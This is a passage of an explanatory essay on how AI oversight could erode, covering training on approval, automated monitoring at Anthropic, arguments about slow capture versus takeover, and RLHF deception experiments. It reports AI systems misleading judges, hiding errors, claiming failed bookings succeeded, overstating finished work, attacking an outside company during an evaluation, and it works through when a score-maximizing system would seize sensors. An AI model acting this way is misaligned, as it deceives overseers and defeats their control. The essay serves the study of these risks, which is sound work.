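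Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, and the pattern could persist without anyone liking Sydney's behaviour.

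Unlike the argument about states, other parts of the cultural argument depend on optimizing for approval. AI companions spread because they offer patience and affection that are hard to find elsewhere, and developers can test many versions of a story or slogan and keep the one that holds attention best. The cultural argument is also the part of this view closest to epistemic capture, because overseers get many of their standards from their culture.

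Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Their case rests on reasoning and historical comparison. They propose ways to track the drift, such as measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes. That share would show how far people have handed over decisions, but not whether the decisions had become worse for them.

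### An index that Claude helped to rate

AI companies already rely on their systems' judgment when they describe those same systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

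IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 542 entries. Claude studied how each kind of task was done and how much of it AI did. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned the level of automation.

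Anthropic presents the index as a way for the public and governments to see how fast AI is taking over AI development, so an error in it would matter. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of human contribution, a second copy of Claude may well overlook it too. The error could make the figure too high or too low, and it could arise even if nothing in Claude's training rewarded a high or low figure. People could check for it by rating 300 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's answers, which would take only about 50 hours at ten minutes a task.

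Checking what the agents do is much harder. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. A person who spent one second on each decision would need over 30 years, so automated monitors do the checking instead. One monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

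Sending people only the most serious cases is a sensible way to prevent approval fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for decisions that need it. But the staff who read those 50 transcripts learn mainly about problems the monitors can recognize. Unless people also read some random transcripts, a type of fault the monitors miss could go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators, who could check both the most serious cases and a random sample.

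### What training on approval adds

So far the decay has come from people and institutions, while the AI system could have stayed exactly the same. Mitchell and colleagues also describe what might happen when developers train the system on the approvals of worn-out overseers:

1. An agent produces more plans and actions than its user can review properly, and the user starts to approve them quickly.
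2. Each approval counts as a success. The record doesn't distinguish ten minutes of checking from a two-second click.
3. Developers use these records to train the next version, or to decide which version to keep.
4. Outputs that are easy to approve therefore become more common, such as confident summaries, simplified plans that read smoothly, and requests that interrupt less.
5. Such outputs invite even less checking, so the next round of approvals contains less information about whether the work was good.

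This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without developers intending it. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and haven't measured it from end to end, but they cite evidence for parts of it, including a study in which users gave good ratings to conversations with Claude that had distorted their beliefs or values. The third step is one weak point, because many developers now train partly on feedback from other AI systems, so tired users matter less to the loop. This also gives alert users less chance to correct the system.

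A hypothetical example shows how the loop differs from ordinary decay. Suppose an agent writes 100 plans, and ten of them contain a serious fault, five in the summary on the first page and five deep in the technical detail. An alert reviewer finds all ten, but a tired one reads only the summaries and misses five. If the agent never changes, the number missed stays at five.

Now suppose developers train the agent on the tired reviewer's decisions. Training removes faults in the summary because they lead to rejections. Faults in the detail go unpenalized, and they might rise to eight if cutting corners there helps the agent produce a cleaner summary. The reviewer approves all 100 plans. More faults get through than before, and he no longer sees the five bad plans that used to remind him to be careful.

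Approval optimization can therefore move faults to places overseers have stopped checking and remove the visible failures that might make them check again, whereas fatigue alone does neither. The colonoscopy study and the history of bank regulation are evidence only for ordinary decay, because neither involved retraining an AI system on its overseers' approval. How much such retraining adds in practice is still unknown.

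An experiment could test whether oversight declines only through ordinary decay or also because the agent is trained on its overseers' approvals. Two groups of overseers would start with the same agent and use it for several months. One group's agent would stay fixed, while developers would regularly retrain the other group's agent on that group's approvals. Researchers would plant the same known errors in both agents' work, and fresh experts would look for other faults the groups had missed. If both groups' ability to catch errors declined at the same rate and the agents' work remained equally sound, ordinary decay would explain the whole decline. If the retrained agent's faults became rarer where its overseers looked and more common where they didn't, training on their approvals would also be weakening oversight.

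Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, job rotation, regular practice without AI, and asking overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's. These should help with ordinary decay whether or not developers retrain the system. If training on approvals and the decay of oversight do reinforce each other, developers also need to check approvals against an independent measure of careful review before training on them. They could plant errors and give less weight to approvals from people who miss them, though any such measure can itself become a target.

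Customers may not welcome these remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. A company that adds pauses and questions could then lose business to one that doesn't. The market would then be optimizing for approval, because the products that survived would be those that required the least effort from their overseers.

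## The view that a slow capture would either be repaired or end in open seizure

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, doubted that a half-captured society could last for decades, as tired reviewers and regulators who share a bank's outlook can last in their posts. Replying to Christiano in a 2019 comment on *What failure looks like*, he wrote that "the intermediate scenarios are unstable". He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and that together they would largely undo harms such as Facebook's manipulation of its users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

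Shulman allowed for a mixed world. AI systems and their robot armies might take over the United States and China, for example, while Japan kept its own AI systems and robot armies under human control. But each country would end up at one extreme or the other.

Shulman's argument depends on whether people have the power to reverse the damage. With epistemic capture, they could keep that power but no longer see any reason to use it. His conclusion would then hold only if something made them notice the damage in time, or if losing the will to act soon led them to lose the power as well.

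### How people might repair a partial capture

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said he somewhat expected society to solve the problem in Part I of Christiano's essay by default. He thought the story seemed to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, even though people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. They wouldn't need to foresee every kind of manipulation as long as their tools for understanding kept up with the tools for persuasion. Experiments on AI-assisted judgment could partly test whether this would happen.

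*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offers a historical reason for optimism. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of problems with many constraints. He and his colleagues used it to great effect, and Dantzig also tried it on his own diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

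Dantzig's formula left out most of what matters in a meal, but this did him no harm because he could see that the answers were absurd. He also had his own idea of a normal dinner to go back to, and eating one would not put him behind a rival. The precedent is weaker when a bad answer looks sensible. If the computer had planned tasty meals that damaged his heart over thirty years, he might have followed the plan and recommended it to friends.

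The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Christiano that the first kind of failure already seemed to be happening. He thought society had little ability left to pursue anything it couldn't measure quickly. Shulman's example gives this some support, since in 2019 people could have stopped companies from maximizing clicks and mostly hadn't. Shulman could answer that they didn't yet have well-aligned AI to help them. But such AI wouldn't remove a company's interest in clicks, so repair also needs someone with the motive and authority to make the company change.

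Christiano was more hopeful than his essay might suggest. He told Shulman that in his median outcome, people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought that even in the typical failure, people solve enough of the problem to prevent the most blatant misbehaviour for a long time, and can build AI systems that help defend them against others.

Using AI to help with the repair has a bootstrapping problem, however. The commenter SoerenMind pointed out that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan works best if people can check the system's solutions, but in that case supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway.

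Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how this could go wrong. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned, uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluation. A fitness-seeking system tries to do well only in ways that someone might check. Research on making AI more capable is much easier to check than safety research or long-term strategy, because researchers can run an experiment and see whether the results improve. The same AI assistants might therefore greatly speed up AI development while producing safety work that only looks good, which Redwood calls "Potemkin work", after the sham villages with impressive fronts.

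If Redwood is right, partly aligned AI could help people build more powerful systems faster than it helps them build better-aligned ones, and the recovery Shulman expected might not begin. Redwood presents its essay as speculation and mentions that sloppy AI work might also slow AI development, which would give human researchers more time.

### Why a search for good reports could end in force

Even an AI system trained to produce pleasing reports might have a reason to turn on the people who read them. Suppose a system runs a chemical plant and scores one point for every month in which nobody reports trouble. If it runs the plant well, it can expect 98 clean months in 100, or about 117.6 points over ten years. Faking the reading of one gas sensor might earn it the point for a bad month. But an inspector with a handheld meter could expose the fake reading, and the managers would then correct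 the score and perhaps replace the system.

To guarantee ten years of clean reports, the system would have to control the sensors, the records and anyone able to inspect the plant or change the score. Doing so would earn the full 120 points, but if a failed attempt earned nothing, trying would raise the expected score only if the chance of success were above 98%. A system that maximized its score would therefore behave well as long as people could probably stop it, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

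The threshold depends on how much the system can expect to earn by cooperating. If the managers planned to replace it after five years, honest work would earn about 59 points, and an attempt would have the higher expected score at any chance of success above 49%. Delayed penalties stop a lot of fraud in Christiano's 2021 story, but they also train the system to take account of what people will discover next year, which gives it a reason to control those people then.

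*Another (outer) alignment failure story* ends in open seizure. The safeguards prevent every disaster that people would notice, until the systems for detecting problems fail without any report showing it. Machines plant security flaws in some sensors, destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice, and disrupt communications. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of perfect news forever. They stop or kill the people who would have intervened.

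Christiano noted that systems with other goals would need to do less. A system whose only goal was a high score for its own copy would need to seize only the hardware it ran on, and one hiding an unrelated goal wouldn't have to corrupt any sensors, as long as people couldn't take back the resources it controlled.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion and manipulation, with physical force coming only after AI was effectively in control. Much of that force might be people fighting other people. This makes capture harder to distinguish from seizure, but Shulman cared most about where the process ended. He complained that readers of Christiano's essay, including a journalist at Vox, thought it meant that AI would make people irrelevant without taking control of the means of coercion.

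One doubt about the argument is whether training produces a system that cares only about appearances. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant in a discussion makes the case for sensor seizure and then questions it. Human feedback rewards a mixture of work that looks good and work that is good, so the system may end up with some concern for real quality, which would weigh against taking over the world to fool some cameras. The other participant expects a system optimized hard against ratings to end up pursuing the rating process itself, because in many situations the ratings are very far from what people want. The plant example assumes this second outcome. If the system also gave some weight to the workers' safety, it would have a reason not to harm them even if every report came back clean.

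### From flattery to takeover

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed case that ordinary approval training could lead to a takeover. She made three assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can. The second is that training on human feedback across many kinds of task is enough to produce models that can do advanced science by themselves. The third is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra considered the second plausible, and adopted the other two to see what would happen without stronger precautions. She thought a takeover was more likely than not if all three held.

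Cotra's example is a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. In the lab, people reward Alex for work that looks good to them, and their judgment has predictable errors. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. A capable model that understood its situation would learn to give the evaluators whatever they reward, even when it knew they would want something else. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". The direct harm at this stage is limited, and she compares it to the way consultants, advertisers and politicians already manage people's impressions.

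After Magma releases Alex, hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies do scientific research, including research that improves Alex. The staff soon understand about as much of what is happening as someone from 1700 would if they watched a speeded-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. In the lab, Alex earned the most reward by doing what people wanted and occasionally manipulating them, but now it can earn more by taking control of the rewards and stopping anyone from taking it back. Cotra argues that most other motives would lead Alex to the same strategy, because control would also give it security and resources.

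Magma might catch an early attempt and penalize it heavily, but Cotra expects this to make Alex more patient and its next attempt harder to foresee. In the essay's *Appendices*, she explains why better evaluators don't solve the problem either. Alex might answer questions from third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then answer sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on up. This would teach Alex not to tell people what they want to hear when someone better informed is checking. But the chain ends with the best judges Magma can find, and Alex could behave as if they were always watching while still exploiting their mistakes.

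Christiano gave a related account in his 2023 talk. He ordered ways of getting undeserved reward, from flattering people to disempowering everyone. In between were writing code that fools its tests, creating false logs, and tampering with a server so that nobody can work out what happened on it. He didn't expect systems to move steadily from one end to the other, because once people start to investigate and punish the middle steps, a system that understands this will stop taking them. This is his fork in the road again, since the system may have become honest or may only be waiting for something people can't punish.

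Some of the early steps have already happened. Redwood Research reports that current models write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files. The incident is evidence that agents trying to do well in an evaluation can attack outsiders and work together, but they did it conspicuously, and people found out. It leaves open whether penalizing such behaviour would make later systems honest or patient.

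A takeover would probably need many systems to act together. Christiano compared their position to that of people considering a revolt. While people are clearly in control, a system that rebels alone can expect other systems to stop it, so each does better by cooperating with people. If enough systems expect a rebellion to succeed, each has a reason to join. A war could trigger this shift by making trouble harder to detect. As some systems misbehave, a loss of control looks more likely, so more join in. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems are needed to start this cascade. This supports the second half of Shulman's claim, because a society could go from slightly impaired control to almost none very quickly.

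Cotra described evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red objects, and then design training that rewards using it. They would correctly predict that the model will do a specific different thing, such as approach purple objects. Doing this repeatedly in different areas would show that they understood how training produces behavior other than what earns the most reward. They might then have grounds for predicting that a powerful model wouldn't play the training game.

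### Systems with small aims and short horizons

The argument for seizure holds only if a system's goals extend far enough into the future to make control worthwhile. A system that pursues only the reward for its current task gains nothing from a takeover that succeeds months later. It might flatter its users on every task without ever having a reason to seize control. Contrary to Shulman's view, slow capture could therefore persist without being repaired or ending in seizure. Overseers' standards could drift for years, as long as the drift was too slow to alarm anyone and the systems' goals were too limited to motivate a takeover.

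Redwood Research gives several reasons to think fitness-seeking systems are less dangerous than systems with a shared long-term plan. People can often satisfy them easily, because a high score takes almost no resources to give. Each copy may pursue only its own score, so it might report another copy's misbehaviour for a reward. A system with a short horizon can't wait for a better opportunity, so it tends to misbehave where people can see it. That should make repair easier, although Redwood warns that the misbehaviour may never look bad enough to make developers more cautious.

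Redwood doesn't expect this to last. Its essay describes three ways a system with modest aims could still contribute to a takeover:

- A copy of the system could acquire a more ambitious goal while at work. It might do so by chance, because someone has given it a very ambitious task, or because it realizes that nobody is scoring it any more and has to decide what to pursue instead. It could then spread the goal through shared memory or messages. Such a change might have to happen only once, since long-term goals give a system a reason to recruit others and short-term goals don't.
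- Someone else could bribe it. An ambitious AI system, or a person seeking power, could promise reward to many copies in return for help. The promise would be credible if a takeover looked likely to succeed, because the winner could pay so cheaply.
- It could decide to enforce what it wants. If taking over became easy enough, even a system with a small goal might find this more reliable than depending on unpredictable people.

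Redwood has its own doubts about the last of these. It shares some of the scepticism that wanting reward on one task would lead directly to conquering the world, and it isn't sure that systems capable of a takeover would still be fitness-seeking. It also describes how developers could unintentionally lengthen a system's horizon. Repeatedly selecting against the misbehaviour they see favours systems that care about being selected, and those systems have more reason to plan ahead.

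These mechanisms also connect capture to seizure. If earlier systems had filled an AI project with work that looked impressive but had little substance, a later system might not have to fight its developers. Redwood suggests that it could steer the project in a direction they didn't want, hiding this behind reports they had already learned to trust.

### Why Christiano still stresses the slow phase

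Christiano agreed with Shulman that a robot takeover would follow the slow phase fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. He expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive shortly before an extreme acceleration in technology, so people would quickly become less able to steer events. He wrote that Part I of his essay was misleading in this sense, and that if machines have enclosed the sun to collect its energy by 2050, it isn't clear anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

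He focused on those years because they would be the last in which people could have acted. By the time robot armies were killing people, it would be far too late, and a sensible observer would blame the earlier moment when events got out of control.

Christiano also thought that imagining killer robots makes alignment look too easy. Someone who imagines them will look for an objective that stops AI from killing people, and he believed fairly simple objectives could do that. For example, developers could train a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. But those videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for humans to comprehend.

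Shulman objected that Christiano's own earlier work described systems that get good videos by tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages that leave hints, and that even a weaker AI system could recognize them and give a low reward. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late. He also suspected that they disagreed because he thought success was likely. People who expect success find narrow failures most realistic, while those who expect failure think first of complete disasters.

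A year may be too short for regulators to absorb an industry's outlook from scratch, but oversight could decay earlier, while AI is still too weak to seize anything. People would then enter the critical year with their judgment already weakened, and perhaps with false confidence in safety plans that AI had helped write. A short slow phase makes this earlier damage more serious because it leaves little time for repair.

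### How researchers have divided the probability

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed specialists to find out which of these outcomes they thought most likely. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers, most at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else.

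| Scenario | Median probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI system quickly takes over the world | 10–12.5% |
| Several AI systems that seek influence take over (Part II of Christiano's essay) | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence (Part I) | 10–12.5% |
| A war that AI made worse | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | 10–12.5% |
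| Anything else | 20% |

The table gives a range because Clarke and colleagues published only the range for the five named scenarios. Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. Almost two-thirds gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

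The survey's definition of the Part I scenario excluded cases where either of the two takeover scenarios also occurred. A slow loss followed by a takeover, as in Christiano's 2021 story, would have counted as a takeover. The survey's median is therefore an estimate for slow loss that never ends in such a takeover, the outcome Shulman considered unstable. The surveyed researchers neither dismissed that outcome nor gave it special weight.

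The figures are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. People who choose to work on AI risk also aren't a neutral sample. A larger 2022 survey of AI researchers asked about the overall chance of very bad outcomes, but Clarke noted that it didn't ask about such scenarios in detail.

Christiano told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his estimates from April 2023, when he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That consisted of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for additional extinction risk, and 15% for other mistakes, such as "driving ourselves crazy" or creating a permanent dystopia. A capture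 that lasted without leading to a takeover would seem to belong in the 15%.

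## Whether training on approval teaches systems to mislead their judges

Christiano and Cotra both expect that a system rewarded for approval will eventually learn to make poor work look good. Their claim is about individual pieces of work, so it is narrower than a claim about epistemic capture. But if training on approval reliably produced honest work, the slow loss of control that Christiano describes would be unlikely to start.

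### A judge who reads only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards when a judge sees only part of what a system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software on someone's computer and a judge rates it from a log. The assistant can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command. If the log doesn't mention a package, the judge can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure, so her rating depends on her guess about which happened.

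For any course of events, Lang and colleagues compare its true value to the judge with the value she expects it to have, given what she saw. The overestimation error is the amount by which her estimate is too high, and it counts as zero when the estimate is correct or too low:

*overestimation error = max(0, judge's estimate − true value)*

The underestimation error is defined the same way, but for estimates that fall below the true value. On average, the judge's estimate exceeds the true value by the overestimation error minus the underestimation error.

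Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the judge had seen everything. With enough ratings, it favours the behaviour with the highest average estimate, which may not be the one with the highest true value. When they differ, the favoured behaviour has a higher estimate but a lower true value than the best behaviour, so the judge must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

If the system looks better to its evaluator and she also overestimates it more, Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If she underestimates it less, but the system gave up something of real value to achieve this, they call it overjustification. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in great detail. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

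The installation example can produce both failures. Suppose not trying scores 0 points, a successful installation scores 10, a failed one scores −5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The assistant succeeds half the time. When the judge sees an empty log, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant didn't try (0) and that it hid a failure (−6), so she values the empty log at −3.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Judge's average estimate |
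|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

Training on the judge's ratings selects the assistant that hides its errors. Its work is only half a point worse than it could have been, but the judge now overestimates it by a point and a half.

A judge would stop this if she were more than five-sixths sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. But suspicion can also backfire. Suppose she is 90% sure, and the chance of a successful installation drops to 10%. The assistant would then do best not to try. But she values an empty log at −5.4 and an openly logged attempt at −3.5 on average, so training selects an assistant that attempts a nearly hopeless installation in order to have something to show her, which is called overjustification.

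Lang and colleagues mention another remedy: combining cheap ratings based on partial information with expensive ones based on the full record. In the first version of the example, if training used the average of the two, hiding errors would still earn a higher rating until the judge inspected two-thirds of the runs. If she deducted 4 points for hiding a failure instead of 1, inspecting one run in nine would be enough. The amount of inspection needed therefore depends heavily on how much the judge penalizes concealment when she finds it.

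"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the judge, and the mathematics does not require the system to intend it. The result also depends on the judge being wrong about how the system usually behaves. Lang and colleagues show that a judge who knew exactly how the system behaved in general and reasoned perfectly would estimate correctly on average, even if she saw nothing of a particular run. Real judges can learn something about a system's usual behavior from experience, but retraining can change that behavior.

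Developers could also try to correct for what the judge can't see. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations, and ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all of them. When they gave the learning algorithm an account of what the simulated judge believed, it produced the right behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. With real people, developers would have to find out what each judge believes. Even if they knew this perfectly, the ratings would sometimes fit several goals equally well, including dangerous ones.

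### Real evaluators and a disputed result

The proof applies to a system that has learned everything the ratings could teach it. Real training may stop well short of that, or may lead to honest work because that is the easier way to a high rating. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real training teaches systems to mislead their judges, using real people and two small language models, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

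The first task was reading comprehension. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and argued for it. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. The researchers counted the program as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

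For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how people checked programs. Because the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This rule's verdicts matched the evaluators' almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts matched one another.

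After training, 35 people recruited through a freelancing site judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after RLHF. "False acceptance" in the table means the share of wrong outputs that evaluators considered correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

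| Task | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

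The share of wrong verdicts rose along with false acceptance, which means that people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the trained models had only written better, their right answers would have been more convincing too, and the share of wrong verdicts needn't have risen. People hadn't become lazier, since they still used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

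Wen and colleagues also examined how RLHF changed the outputs. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and one evaluator was completely persuaded by statistics it had invented. The trained programming model's code was tangled and had fewer separate functions, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and relied on their tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

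For comparison, the researchers trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

The paper is important because it claims that ordinary training practice produced the misleading behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the trained reading model answered "A" almost every time in some runs and "B" almost every time in others. They then found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Using another language model, they estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage.

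The reading model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognize one, so there was little to learn besides writing persuasive arguments. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model that could read the whole passage, and a reward model that could also see it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of the model earning more reward while getting worse at the task.

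It isn't entirely clear which change made the difference. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers. This might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't retrain that model to check.

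Wen and colleagues said the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. That is a fair description of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model writing the answers couldn't read the passage. A company training a model would normally consider that a bug.

The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to persuade a judge who can't check them, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model can find the right answer. Together, the two experiments suggest that a great deal depends on whether the model can reliably earn approval by doing the work properly. Christiano worries about a later stage, when the system can do the work but people can no longer tell whether it has. Neither experiment tests that situation, because the model in the original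 knew little more than its judge, and the judge in the repeat could see the passage.

### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

Carroll, who helped write the critique, doesn't doubt the general danger. He was also joint first author of an experiment on feedback from users, who reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, whereas paid raters are usually anonymous to the system.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new version.

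They built four kinds of conversation. In one, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and responded well to encouragement. In another, a user asked political questions and liked to hear agreement. In a third, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. In the last, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. This resembles the full restaurant example from Dragan, who was one of the co-authors.

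Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned harmful behaviour in all four. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. In the booking conversations, it said that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This first model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers found the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion.

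These results are less surprising than they may sound, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward the harmful answers, and a system trained on reward learns whatever earns it. Still, the chatbot at first behaved well in nearly all the conversations, and the new training quickly overrode its earlier safety training even though the method reinforced only answers that the chatbot happened to produce.

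Williams and colleagues got a more troubling result when they made most users sensible. In the conversations about temptations, they varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement, down to 2%. The opening text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. The researchers got similar results with other differences between the two groups, so the effect didn't depend on a label as blunt as "gullible".

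An audit could easily miss this. If 2% of users are susceptible and an inspector reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 36% chance that none involves a susceptible user. An average over all users would also barely change. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as it had before the training.

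The attempted fixes had mixed results. The researchers first added ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. They then had another AI model remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and became more inclined to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to object to.

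Of the two outcomes Christiano described, the booking chatbot's training led to the one where it learned to avoid only what the filter detected. This didn't appear to require long-term planning, because the filter caught one kind of misleading answer more reliably than another, and training favored the kind it more often missed.

The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's message. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but caution that such text may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Either way, the reasoning could reassure a judge who read it as an extra check.

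The same mechanism could matter more for overseers than for ordinary users. An AI system that works for the same official every week has information about which pages she reads and which claims she questions. If developers trained it on approvals from many officials, it might learn to be careful only with those who check its work. Williams and colleagues didn't test this. The susceptible users in their study wanted encouragement, while an official usually wants the job done properly but may be short of time.

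### Overselling in current systems

Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes much more capable models doing real work, but it does not report an experiment. He complains that the work of Anthropic's Opus models looked better than it was, and he bases this on several specific cases.

He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop them partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the ability to stop operations or do any of the testing in its plan. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

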